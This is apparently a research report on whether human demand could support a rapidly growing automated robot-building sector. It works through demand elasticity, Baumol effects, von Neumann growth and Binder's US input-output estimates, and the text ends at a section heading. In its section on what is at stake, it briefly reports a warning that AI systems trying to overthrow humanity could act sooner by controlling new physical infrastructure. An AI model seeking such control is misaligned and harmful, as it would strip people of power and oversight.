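# Whether the human economy can absorb the output of a rapidly growing robot-manufacturing sector

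## The question and the background it needs

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which robots build the factories that build more robots, so that physical output grows many times faster than it does now. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimated from US industry statistics that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. One reader of Binder's estimates objected that firms make things today because a person eventually wants them, and asked who would be buying a car every other day if output kept doubling. Understanding AI's newsletter article *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* raises the same worry about forecasts of growth as high as 30 per cent a year.

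A household that now replaces its car every ten years would have to buy about 1,800 times as many to get a new one every other day, which is nearly eleven doublings. If output doubled every year, households would have to buy cars at this absurd rate after about a decade. If it doubled every month, the pace the reader had in mind, they would have to do so within a year. This holds only if the economy keeps making today's mix of goods. A fast-growing economy might instead make mostly machines, with factories buying from other factories. How far that answers the objection depends on what those factories still have to buy from people.

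### The industrial explosion hypothesis

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the hypothesis in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They call the paper a rough research note. It divides the process into three stages.

At first, people still do the physical work, with AI guiding them. Workers carry phones or wear cameras, and software monitors what they do, advises them in real time and coordinates whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Roughly a doubling would come from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

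Then robots and other machines take over the physical work, including the work of making robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because factories can do so collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, the first doublings would take about a year. They reach that figure in two ways. First, they start from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its plant and equipment. At that rate the plant could reproduce itself in about two years, and they expect round-the-clock running and better management to shorten the time. Second, they estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its own cost. Their appendix ends with a looser figure, "a few years", so the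 estimate is good only to an order of magnitude.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the atomic scale up and might double in number in days or weeks. The argument for this stage rests mostly on an analogy with living things such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days.

All of this concerns what production could do once machines can do the work. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and a lack of paying customers is one thing that could make an explosion unlikely even if it is possible.

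### A sector that still buys from people

In Binder's main case, a lack of outside buyers would matter little. He assumes a sector that needs neither human labour nor any input from the rest of the economy, so it could keep building for as long as its owners wished, even if nobody outside bought anything. The harder case is the earlier stage, when machines make most of what they need and people supply the rest.

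In this report, the automated sector is the factories, robots, mines and data centres that run with little or no human labour and reinvest much of their output. The outside economy is everyone they trade with: households, human-run firms, owners of land and minerals, and governments. Bought-in inputs are what the automated sector must buy from the outside economy. They might include repairs that robots cannot yet do, specialised components, legal work or mining rights.

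Suppose, for illustration, that the sector produces $100 billion of goods a year and buys in $10 billion of inputs. Its bought-in share, the cost of those inputs as a fraction of the value of its output, is 10 per cent. It can keep up to $90 billion of its output for its own expansion. It has to earn the $10 billion for inputs from outsiders, raise it from investors or governments, or avoid spending it by learning to do without the inputs. If the sector's methods and all prices stay the same, the input bill doubles each time the sector doubles, reaching about $10 trillion a year after ten doublings. In practice, prices would change, and much depends on which way they move.

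Binder does consider tasks that machines cannot do. If people must still handle one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen could move over. This is a good answer to the worry about a shortage of workers, but he does not address how the sector would pay them, either there or in his companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*. In the simple model that opens the companion piece, investors divert part of national output to the new sector (at most about 13 per cent in the US case, the share that now goes into structures, equipment and housing). The sector uses those goods and services to build up its capital and reinvests everything it makes, so nothing flows back to the rest of the economy. This is a reasonable simplification for working out what is physically feasible, but in a market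 economy the people who supply those goods and services expect something in return.

### Three questions inside one objection

"Who would buy it all?" runs together several things that can have different answers.

The automated sector can pay for its inputs if the money it earns or raises from outsiders covers what it buys from them. It doesn't need to sell its whole output to do this, and if the bill is small enough, a few customers will be enough.

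Do people want the output? This concerns tastes. A prosperous family could afford a fourth washing machine and has no use for it.

One question is whether the people who want the robots' output have the income to buy it. The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed a report by Davidson in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* (2021). In reply, Davidson noted that some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average output per person worldwide is about $10,000. Most people probably consume so much less because they lack money, not because they want nothing more. Automation could leave anyone who lives on a wage with even less to spend.

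These questions can have different answers. If a government orders a million robots, the sector can pay its suppliers even if no household wants a robot. People may also want a product, have the money for it and buy it in record amounts, while the price falls so far that its makers cannot cover their costs.

### The economic terms

An ordinary bakery is enough to explain the vocabulary.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the bakery cuts the price of a loaf by 10 per cent and sells 20 per cent more loaves, the elasticity is about two, and the bakery's takings rise by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If it sells only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is about a half and takings fall by 5.5 per cent. A price cut increases takings if the elasticity is above one and reduces them if it is below one.

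Satiation is the point at which people want little more of a good, however cheap it becomes. A family with enough bread will not take home ten more loaves even if they are free. Elasticity can therefore change as the price falls, because the first cuts may attract many new buyers and later ones almost none.

Capital goods are machines, buildings and equipment that serve to produce other things. The baker's oven is one; the loaf is not.

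Final demand covers purchases for consumption, investment, government use or export, but not purchases that a firm uses up in making something else. A household's loaf of bread counts, but the flour the baker used to make it does not. The baker's new oven also counts, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics includes goods sold for capital investment in final demand. This complicates the objection about the car, since official statistics already treat a factory that buys a robot as a final buyer, even though it is not a household. But this classification doesn't show whether such purchases can keep a whole economy going.

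The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. After a bakery pays for its flour, power and rent, it divides the rest between the staff's wages and the owner's profit, and the fraction that goes to wages is the bakery's labour share. Economics textbooks traditionally put the labour share for the whole economy at about two-thirds, though measures that leave out the self-employed are lower. Most people's ability to buy things therefore depends on income from work, which automation might reduce.

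### Physical output and its money value

The money value of output is price multiplied by quantity, so a sector that makes twice as much and sells it at half the price earns no more than before. Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine harvester. Productivity gains like this made corn far cheaper, and farming has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. In computing, the number of calculations that a given sum buys has grown by over 30 per cent a year, but overall economic growth has not sped up.

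The effect remains after adjusting for inflation. To combine goods and services as different as corn and haircuts, statisticians have to weight each by what people spend on it. So a good whose share of spending shrinks counts for less in the total, however fast its quantity grows.

Solar panels show the same thing over a much shorter span. In 2025 China's exports of solar cells rose by nearly 73 per cent but their value fell, according to Caixin Global's *China's Green Export Boom Clouded by Falling Solar Prices* (2026). PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years* reports that from January to October, export volumes of wafers, cells and finished modules all grew while the total value of solar exports dropped by 3.2 per cent. Manufacturers were losing money on products that people wanted and could afford. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets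 2025* (2026) records that module prices in China fell more than 60 per cent from their 2023 levels and that manufacturers' cumulative losses approached $5 billion.

The example has limits because a glut of factories drove those prices down, and a glut can end. TaiyangNews' *CPIA*, a report on the Chinese industry association's figures, shows that export value rose again, by 24.3 per cent, in the first half of 2026, partly because new solar factories outside China were buying Chinese cells and wafers. Some of that rise may have been a rush to ship before China withdrew an export tax rebate in April. Caixin Global notes that Chinese exports of lithium-ion batteries and electric cars did rise in value in 2025. So revenue can fall in a fast-growing industry, and how often it does depends on the elasticity of demand for what the industry sells.

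Measuring growth of this kind with a single number raises a deeper difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell asks listeners to imagine an economy whose only consumption good is horses. Ten horses are better than five, and any ordinary index will record that consumption has doubled. If the number of horses grows without limit, so does the index. But horses alone can only make life so good, and Trammell puts that limit below the life of a middle-class American today. Measured consumption can therefore become infinite while people are satiated.

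Binder avoids these problems by measuring physical output without converting it into GDP. He gives two reasons. First, when machines make everything, including more machines, goods become so cheap that the prices used in any conversion lose their meaning. Second, the things he cares about, which are military power, human employment and material abundance, depend on how much gets built and hardly at all on its price.

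Physical output is a persuasive measure of power, since a tank shoots just as well if it cost a tenth as much. Using this measure also means that Binder and Jones disagree less than they seem to, because steel output could double every year while GDP grew modestly. But a sector that buys some of its inputs cannot ignore money value, because it has to pay its suppliers in money or in goods they value as highly. The collapse in price that Binder expects would make the sector's products abundant, but it might also leave the sector with less to spend on whatever it cannot make itself.

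### What is at stake

The pace of growth matters mainly because it affects who ends up with power. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if an industrial explosion is fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. They add that AI systems trying to overthrow humanity could do so sooner, since many ways of doing this depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss how an economy twice the size of a rival's could amount to a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Binder also worries about domestic politics, because a state that no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to listen to them.

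Demand affects this through the doubling time. When output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, as Binder points out. If a shortage of paying customers stretched the doubling time to five years, the same head start would mean only about a third more production, and rivals, legislatures and voters would have years to react. The shortage would not slow everyone equally, though, because a government that buys weapons for itself does not have to wait for households to want them.

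If weak demand doesn't slow growth much, or at all, other limits would have to. Binder doubts that most of them would have much effect. He finds that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and he calculates that output would double in well under two years even with construction delays. He thinks regulation could slow the build-out but would be very unlikely to stop it, because if one country banned robots, a neighbour that allowed them would build them and collect the profits. A ban would need to cover practically every country to work.

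## How falling prices change what the sector can buy

A sector that makes $100 billion of goods a year and buys $10 billion of inputs from outside can pay for them by selling a tenth of its output. If the sector doubles in size, a tenth is still enough only if its prices stay the same. But people rarely buy twice as much of something unless it gets cheaper. If prices fall with each doubling, the sector has to sell a growing fraction of its output to pay for its inputs, which leaves a smaller fraction for building new factories.

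### The sector's budget

Over any year, the sector's dealings with the outside economy have to balance:

outside sales + outside finance = bought-in inputs

Outside finance is money that investors, lenders or governments put into the sector without taking goods in return, so a government order for robots counts as a sale. Profits that the owners take out and spend elsewhere, and taxes on the sector, would add to the right-hand side, so leaving them out is the most favorable assumption for the sector.

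This sum excludes sales between automated firms. When an automated steel mill supplies a robot factory, the payment stays within the sector, so the purchase brings in no outside money and needs none. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, sorts everything an economy makes into goods used up in production, new capital, replacements for worn-out capital, household consumption and exports. The first three can all stay inside the automated sector. Only sales to households and exports bring in outside money, and Binder can set both to zero because his sector buys nothing from outside.

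### How far sales can carry growth

Now suppose the sector does buy from outside, starts with a balanced budget, and gets no outside finance. Suppose also that outsiders' demand, input prices, and the bought-in inputs needed per unit of output all stay the same. These assumptions would not hold exactly, so what follows is an illustration, not a forecast.

Let the elasticity of outside demand be e, and let it stay the same however cheap the product becomes. The quantity that outsiders buy is then proportional to the price to the power −e. Turned round, the price they will pay is proportional to the quantity to the power −1/e. Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to

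quantity^(1 − 1/e)

With an elasticity of two, revenue grows as the square root of the quantity sold. If the sector initially makes 100 units of output and sells 10 of them at $1 billion each, it can pay its suppliers' $10 billion bill. When it makes 200 units, the bill doubles to $20 billion. To pay it, the sector has to sell four times as many units as before, 40 at $500 million each, which is a fifth of its output. At four times its original size, it has to sell two-fifths of its output. At ten times, it has to sell all 1,000 units at $100 million each to pay its suppliers, leaving none to build with.

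The general rule follows in the same way. Let m be the bought-in share at the start and let output grow x-fold. The input bill also grows x-fold, so revenue must too. If e is above one, outside sales must therefore rise by a factor of x^(e/(e−1)). Dividing by the growth in output gives the share of output that the sector must sell outside:

m × x^(1/(e−1))

When this share reaches one, growth has to stop. That happens at

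x = (1/m)^(e−1)

The same limit follows more intuitively from the price of a unit. Growth stops when that price falls to the cost of the bought-in inputs the unit contains. Below that price, every extra sale loses money, even if the steel, power and machine time used to make the product were free.

| Bought-in share at the start | Elasticity of outside demand | Growth stops when output reaches | Number of doublings |
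|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 times the starting level | 0.7 |
| 40% | 3 | 6.3 times | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.5 times | 2.2 |
| 5% | 3 | 400 times | 8.6 |

If output doubled once a year, the sector with a 40 per cent bought-in share and an elasticity of 1.5 would reach its limit in eight months, while the one with a 5 per cent share and an elasticity of three would take more than eight years. Lowering the bought-in share also raises the limit more when the elasticity is high. Cutting the share from 40 to 5 per cent multiplies the limit by less than three when the elasticity is 1.5, but by 64 when it is three.

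These limits overstate how far the sector could grow, because it has to replace machines that wear out and so would stop growing before it sold all its output to outsiders. Growth would also slow long before then. In the 400-fold case, the sector has to sell half its output by the time it has grown a hundredfold. A constant elasticity of three is also a strong assumption over such a range, since buyers may become satiated. If elasticity drops below one as prices fall, further price cuts reduce revenue.

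The limits are too strict in another respect. What the sector spends on inputs is income for its suppliers, and some of that money may come back to the sector as new orders.

### When demand is inelastic

At an elasticity of exactly one, revenue is the same however much the sector sells. The sector in the example earns $10 billion from 10 units or from 10,000, so it can never pay for more repair crews than it started with. Below one, revenue falls as sales rise. If the elasticity is a half, doubling the number of units sold cuts the price to a quarter and halves revenue. A sector that starts in balance therefore cannot expand by selling more. One that starts with a surplus has some room to expand. If its revenue were twice its input bill and the elasticity were one, it could double in size once by reinvesting the profits it used to pay out.

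A single company or state that controlled the whole sector could benefit from the same inelastic demand that ruins a competitive industry. With an elasticity of a half, it could sell half as many units at four times the price, double its revenue, and keep the unsold goods for its own expansion. This would work only until the price rose so high that buyers switched to human-made alternatives or did without, which would make demand elastic.

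Competing firms cannot raise their revenue by selling less, because each is too small to move the price much. A firm that holds goods back loses revenue, while its rivals benefit from any small price rise. Firms that need cash to pay their suppliers will each sell more, and together they drive down the price. The number of owners therefore matters most when demand is inelastic, since with elastic demand even a monopolist would bring in less money by selling less.

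### Doing without bought-in inputs

The sector can keep growing if each unit of output needs less and less from outside. Suppose output grows at a steady rate g and the sector always sells the same fraction of it. The price then falls at a rate of g/e a year. If bought-in needs per unit fall at the same rate, the bought-in share stays constant and the budget stays in balance.

If output doubles every year and the elasticity is 1.5, the price falls by about 37 per cent a year, so needs per unit must fall just as fast. The required fall is 21 per cent a year at an elasticity of three and 50 per cent at an elasticity of one, where the total bill cannot grow at all.

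If output doubles every year for ten years at an elasticity of 1.5, it rises about a thousandfold, while the inputs needed per unit fall to about 1 per cent of their original level. The $10 billion bill then grows to about $100 billion. It would reach $10 trillion if the inputs needed per unit did not fall.

By historical standards, 37 per cent a year is extremely fast. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how quickly various US industries have raised the effective productivity of labour. The figure for private business as a whole was 2.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. The highest was for computers and electronics, at 15 per cent a year from 1987 to 2017, which corresponds to a fall of about 14 per cent a year in the labour needed per unit. The automated sector would have to reduce its reliance on outside suppliers much faster than that. This record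 does not rule out a faster fall, because labour is only one of the things the sector might buy in, and no past industry had AI that could take over human work in general.

The savings may come in jumps. A robot that can do its own repairs, for example, eliminates an entire expense at once. An eightfold cut in needs per unit, equivalent to a fall from a 40 per cent share to 5 per cent, would match four and a half years of steady 37 per cent annual reductions.

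Cheaper production inside the sector does not change the limit, because the formula for the limit does not include internal costs. Suppose engineers find a way to build a robot with half the machine time. The sector can then grow faster, and the price of robots will probably fall faster too, but a lawyer who works for the sector will charge the same fee. Lower internal costs bring the sector closer to the limit, because they leave more output to sell after the sector has replaced its worn-out machines. The limit changes only if the sector saves on bought-in inputs or their prices fall.

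### The same problem across the whole economy

If the automated sector made a large share of what people buy, how well it did would depend on how readily people switch between its goods and everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people increase their purchases of one good relative to another when the first good's relative price falls by 1 per cent. If robot-made furniture becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to haircuts and people buy 2 per cent more furniture per haircut, the elasticity is two.

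As in the earlier formula, the ratio of spending on automated goods to spending on everything else varies as the ratio of their quantities to the power 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose people start by dividing their spending equally between the two, and automated output then grows a thousandfold while other output stays the same. Automated goods end up with 97 per cent of all spending if σ is 2, but only 0.1 per cent if σ is 0.5.

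The difference matters for the sector's budget because the sector buys its inputs from the part of the economy that has not become cheap. With σ at a half, the thousandfold larger output would buy only a thousandth as much human work as before. Consumers' gains would also be limited, because total output, as measured by a standard index, could at most double however far automated output rose.

The unfavourable case is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs four players, just as it did two hundred years ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people go on attending concerts anyway, a growing share of spending goes to the activity whose productivity has improved least, and overall economic growth slows towards the pace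 of that activity. The automated sector still has to pay mechanics, lawyers and landowners, who could take a growing share of its spending in the same way.

The opposite can also happen. People can switch so strongly to the goods that are getting cheaper that those goods come to dominate the economy, which Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calls "cost euphoria". In his two-good model, the ratio of spending on the two goods changes each year by (σ − 1) times the gap between their rates of productivity growth. If σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percentage points a year faster for one good than for the other, spending on it relative to the other rises by 2.5 per cent a year. Nordhaus notes that this is close to what happened with computers in the decade after 2000. They got about 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods, and their share of consumption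 rose from 2.0 per cent to almost exactly the 2.6 per cent that the model implies.

### Nordhaus's test of consumer spending

To find out which case describes American consumers, Nordhaus used official spending and price data going back to 1929 for 89 categories, from owner-occupied housing to food that farm families grow for themselves. For each period, he tested whether categories whose relative price had risen gained or lost share of spending. A positive coefficient means that the share rose with the price, which indicates inelastic demand. One minus the coefficient gives a rough average elasticity.

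| Period | Nordhaus's coefficient | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Nordhaus concluded that demand is inelastic on the whole and that shifts in spending have slowed growth in total consumption very slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

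For the automated sector, the period-by-period results are more informative than the pooled one. Much of the evidence for inelastic demand comes from the two decades after 1948. Since 1969 the estimates have been close to one, and the latest, 1.17, is above one but not by enough to exclude chance. The recent estimates are less discouraging than the pooled figure, but even if 1.17 were exactly right, a sector with a bought-in share of 5 per cent could grow only about 1.7-fold on sales alone.

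The method also has a weakness, which Nordhaus partly acknowledges. It assumes that price changes are unrelated to which goods people buy more of as they grow richer. If richer families wanted more medical care regardless of its price, and its price happened to rise, the effect of income would look like inelastic demand. The data also cover broad categories, and most of their prices changed slowly. Demand for a specific new product whose price falls by a third every year could behave quite differently.

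Information technology comes nearest to that. Nordhaus looked separately at six groups of information technology products between 1990 and 2012. Information equipment got 21 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods, and its share of spending rose by 4.7 per cent a year. That would imply a price elasticity of demand of a little over 1.2 if falling prices explained the whole increase. Spending on internet services soared, but many people were buying these new services for the first time. Video and photographic equipment also got cheaper, but their shares of spending fell. Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand across the six groups.

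Businesses seem to have followed a similar course, with strong responses at first and weaker ones later. For the equipment with which firms process information, Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of about 1.6 over 1929–2015 as a whole, but only 0.7 after 2000. For computers alone, the later figure was 0.6. (Software stayed elastic, at 1.25.)

Jones and Tonetti tracked the share of US private-business income that goes to the owners of computers as a return on their investment. It rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that the computing power on a desk today is roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s.

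Computers are probably the best precedent for an automated sector's finances, because no other important product has become so abundant so quickly. They spread into almost everything, as an optimist about demand would have predicted, but their owners still ended up with a smaller share of income. A smaller share of a growing economy can still be more money, but an input bill that doubled every year would soon outgrow an economy growing at 2 or 3 per cent.

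### The race between cheaper goods and wider automation

Automation also extends to new tasks, whereas this section has so far assumed that machines make a fixed list of things at falling prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes both falling prices and newly automated tasks in one model. Production in the model requires many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, so plenty of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. People do each task until it is automated.

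Two forces then pull on the share of spending that goes to automated tasks. As machines multiply, whatever they produce gets cheaper and its share shrinks, which is Baumol's effect. As people automate more tasks, the share grows. In symbols, if β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the amount of machinery and L the number of workers, spending on automated tasks relative to the rest is

(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

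With σ at a half, this becomes (β/(1−β))² divided by K/L. If machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing 90 per cent, the squared term rises 81-fold, so machinery per worker could also rise 81-fold before the automated share of spending fell below its starting level. If machinery per worker rose a thousandfold, machines would have to do about 97 per cent of tasks to keep that share from falling. This is the economy-wide equivalent of cutting bought-in needs as fast as the price falls.

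The outcome depends on how fast automation spreads. In one of the chapter's simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year, so machines eventually do almost everything. Yet automated goods settle at only about a third of total spending, and workers still earn the other two-thirds for doing an ever-smaller share of tasks, which is alarming for a sector that has to pay them. But according to a footnote, if automation is fast enough, the share of spending on automated goods rises towards 100 per cent.

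*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches the faster outcome on its own. In this economy, the machines that could take over the next human task improve about as quickly as those already at work, so automation keeps spreading and outweighs Baumol's effect. In the long run the economy becomes fully automated. This result depends on returns to additional data not diminishing too sharply, an assumption about future AI that is hard to test with past growth statistics.

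Economists who expect slow growth usually emphasise the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti call these weak links, because the scarcest task limits output. They set σ at 0.3, citing studies that mostly put substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also reports that most estimates are well below one, but notes Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI will make substitution much easier. With σ at 0.3, machines would have to do more than 99 per cent of tasks to hold their share of spending in the thousandfold example.

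Jones and Tonetti's history of US growth supports the idea that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines at tasks they already do. They estimate that private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved at the same pace but no new tasks had been automated after 1950. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks were automated and when, a step they call heroic.

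In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of weak links are automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

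In *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debate whether bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. Besiroglu, a researcher who expects such growth, thinks they would only delay it. He argues that even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks, output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold, because digital workers are easy to copy and people could concentrate on the remaining tasks. He adds that whatever holds up growth becomes expensive, which gives investors a reason to automate it next. Clancy, an economist, replies that this incentive has existed for a century, and that growth stayed at about 2 per cent even as wages rose, firms spent far more on research, and machines took over work on docks and assembly lines.

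Besiroglu's point about incentives applies especially to a sector short of outside money, which would try to replace its most expensive suppliers first. His larger claim, though, is about how much the economy could produce, and a hundredfold rise in output does not by itself give the sector the money to pay the people who do the remaining quarter of the tasks. If their work is hard to substitute, it would become worth more and more of the sector's goods.

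### Signs that the balance is shifting

Nordhaus also ran six tests for evidence that machines were taking over production. Four were negative or ambiguous. Two were mildly positive, because capital owners' share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. But they were rising so slowly that he put a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, about a century away or more. His data end around 2015, before large language models.

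Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of these tests every month as part of a set of twelve indicators. On 1 July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation, and growth in output and productivity was close to its usual level. It counted capital's rising share of income and the growing share of software and research in business assets as strong evidence. But its method compares current figures with 2010 levels, so the continuation of an old trend can also count as strong evidence. Information-processing equipment has regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, which suggests that firms' spending on computers may be recovering from the decline Nordhaus found.

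None of the twelve indicators updates the test of consumer spending, but one comes close to measuring the bought-in share. For each dollar spent on a product, the lab calculates how much ultimately goes to owners of capital and how much to workers across the whole supply chain. A product with a capital share of 100 per cent would need no human labour at any stage, and machines could make more machines in a closed loop. The capital share is an imperfect guide to the bought-in share, because payments to an outside mine owner count as capital income even though the automated sector would still have to fund them. In electronics, where one might expect the loop to start closing, the capital share has been flat or falling slightly.

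## Whether a machine-building sector can be its own customer

Sales between automated firms cancel out in the sector's combined budget, but they could still be most of its activity. If robots dig ore, mills turn it into steel and factories turn the steel into more robots, the sector could grow many times larger while selling almost nothing to anyone else. The question of how fast it could grow this way has a known mathematical solution, but economists have argued for more than a century about whether its owners would keep it growing.

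### Von Neumann's growth calculation

The mathematician John von Neumann presented a model of an economy that makes its goods mainly out of other goods to a Princeton seminar in 1932. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) is the English version of his paper. He assumed that doubling every input doubles output, that labour and natural resources never run short, and that people consume only the necessities of life, so that all other income goes back into production. These assumptions suit robots better than people, because a robot's necessities are electricity and spare parts, and a factory can build more robots.

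Suppose an economy has two industries, steel and machine-building, and 100 identical machines. In a year, one machine can either make 20 tonnes of steel or build two new machines, each of which takes 10 tonnes of steel. One machine in ten wears out every year. Growth depends on how the owners divide the machines between the two industries.

| Machines in steel mills | Machines in machine factories | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Growth after replacing worn-out machines |
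|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 40 | 30% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 20 | 80 | 400 | 40 | 30% |

If 80 of the 100 machines are in the mills, the factories can use only a quarter of the steel. If only 20 are, most of the factories' machines stand idle for lack of steel. An even split wastes nothing, and the stock of machines grows from 100 to 190 to 361 in two years. No other split produces faster growth, so 90 per cent a year is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can expand with its present methods if it reinvests all its output.

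Every firm in this example has customers and makes a profit, even though the economy has no consumers. Suppose steel sells for $1,000 a tonne and a machine for $20,000. A machine in a mill makes $20,000 worth of steel a year. A machine in a factory turns $20,000 worth of steel into two machines worth $40,000, so it also earns $20,000. In either industry a machine earns its own price in a year, or 90 per cent of it after wear. The economy also grows by 90 per cent a year, and von Neumann proved that the interest rate in such an economy always equals its growth rate. He also showed that any good the economy makes too much of has a price of zero, as steel would if 80 machines were in the mills.

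For an economy with hundreds of goods, the same balance has to hold for each one:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × amount in use as capital

Here g is the growth rate. For machines in the example, this becomes 100 = 0 + 10 + 0.9 × 100. If there is only one way to make each good, only one value of g balances all the goods at once with some of each being made. If there are several ways, we also have to find the best combination. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a programming lesson for economists, uses linear programming to do this.

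### Binder's estimate for the United States

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied this calculation to US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. He combined them with official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast these wear out. He added the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on.

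He then replaced the workers with capital. Each industry must own enough robots to do its physical work, at a central estimate of $30,000 per robot body. A robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, valued at a human wage of $30 an hour. Its payback time, the time it must work before the value it produces equals its cost, is about six weeks. The software that controls the robots and does the office work runs in data centres, whose operators own the servers and sell computing to everyone else. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. It replaces more than a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week.

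The economy as a whole doubles much more slowly than this, because robots also need factories, machine tools, power stations and roads, which make up most of what the sector has to copy. The six-week figure also values a robot's work at a human wage, which might fall once there are millions of robots.

Binder's growth rates depend on how many hours a week the plants run:

| How plants run | Growth rate if labour is free | Growth rate with robots and computing | Growth rate if these cost ten times more | Doubling time with robots and computing |
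|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

The rates are per year and compound continuously. Replacing workers costs so little relative to other costs that a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time by less than a factor of two. But estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of ten thousand, so a tenfold test covers only part of the uncertainty.

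Binder then doubles the cost of mining and fossil fuels and adds average delays of a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Growth falls to 0.59 a year (a doubling time of 1.2 years) with plants running round the clock, and to 0.95 a year (nine months) with no stops at all. A power grid of solar panels and batteries would slow growth further. Allowing methods to change would speed it up, since firms could drop offices and other things that exist only for human staff, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

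In an economy growing at its maximum rate, construction would rise from under 5 per cent of output to almost 20 per cent, and machinery from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Together with metals, metal products, electronics and vehicles, they would rise from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robots themselves would make up only 1.4 per cent. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, because they use today's prices, but the direction is clear enough to show that nobody would have to buy a car every other day to absorb the output. The vehicle industry would more than triple its share, but in this calculation firms use all the vehicles.

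Growth theory also supports this result, without using input-output tables. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed several strands of research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate and lower the labour share. Automating research would accelerate the change but might not be enough to cause it. Binder's basic result therefore follows from the assumption that machines can make everything machines need, which sets the bought-in share at zero, and doesn't depend on the details of American industry in 2017. His factories and data centres still use services such as advertising and property management, but he assumes that machines provide those too. His estimate of the equipment needed to mine poorer ores doesn't cover how much the owner of the ore could charge.

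### What happens when people consume some of the output

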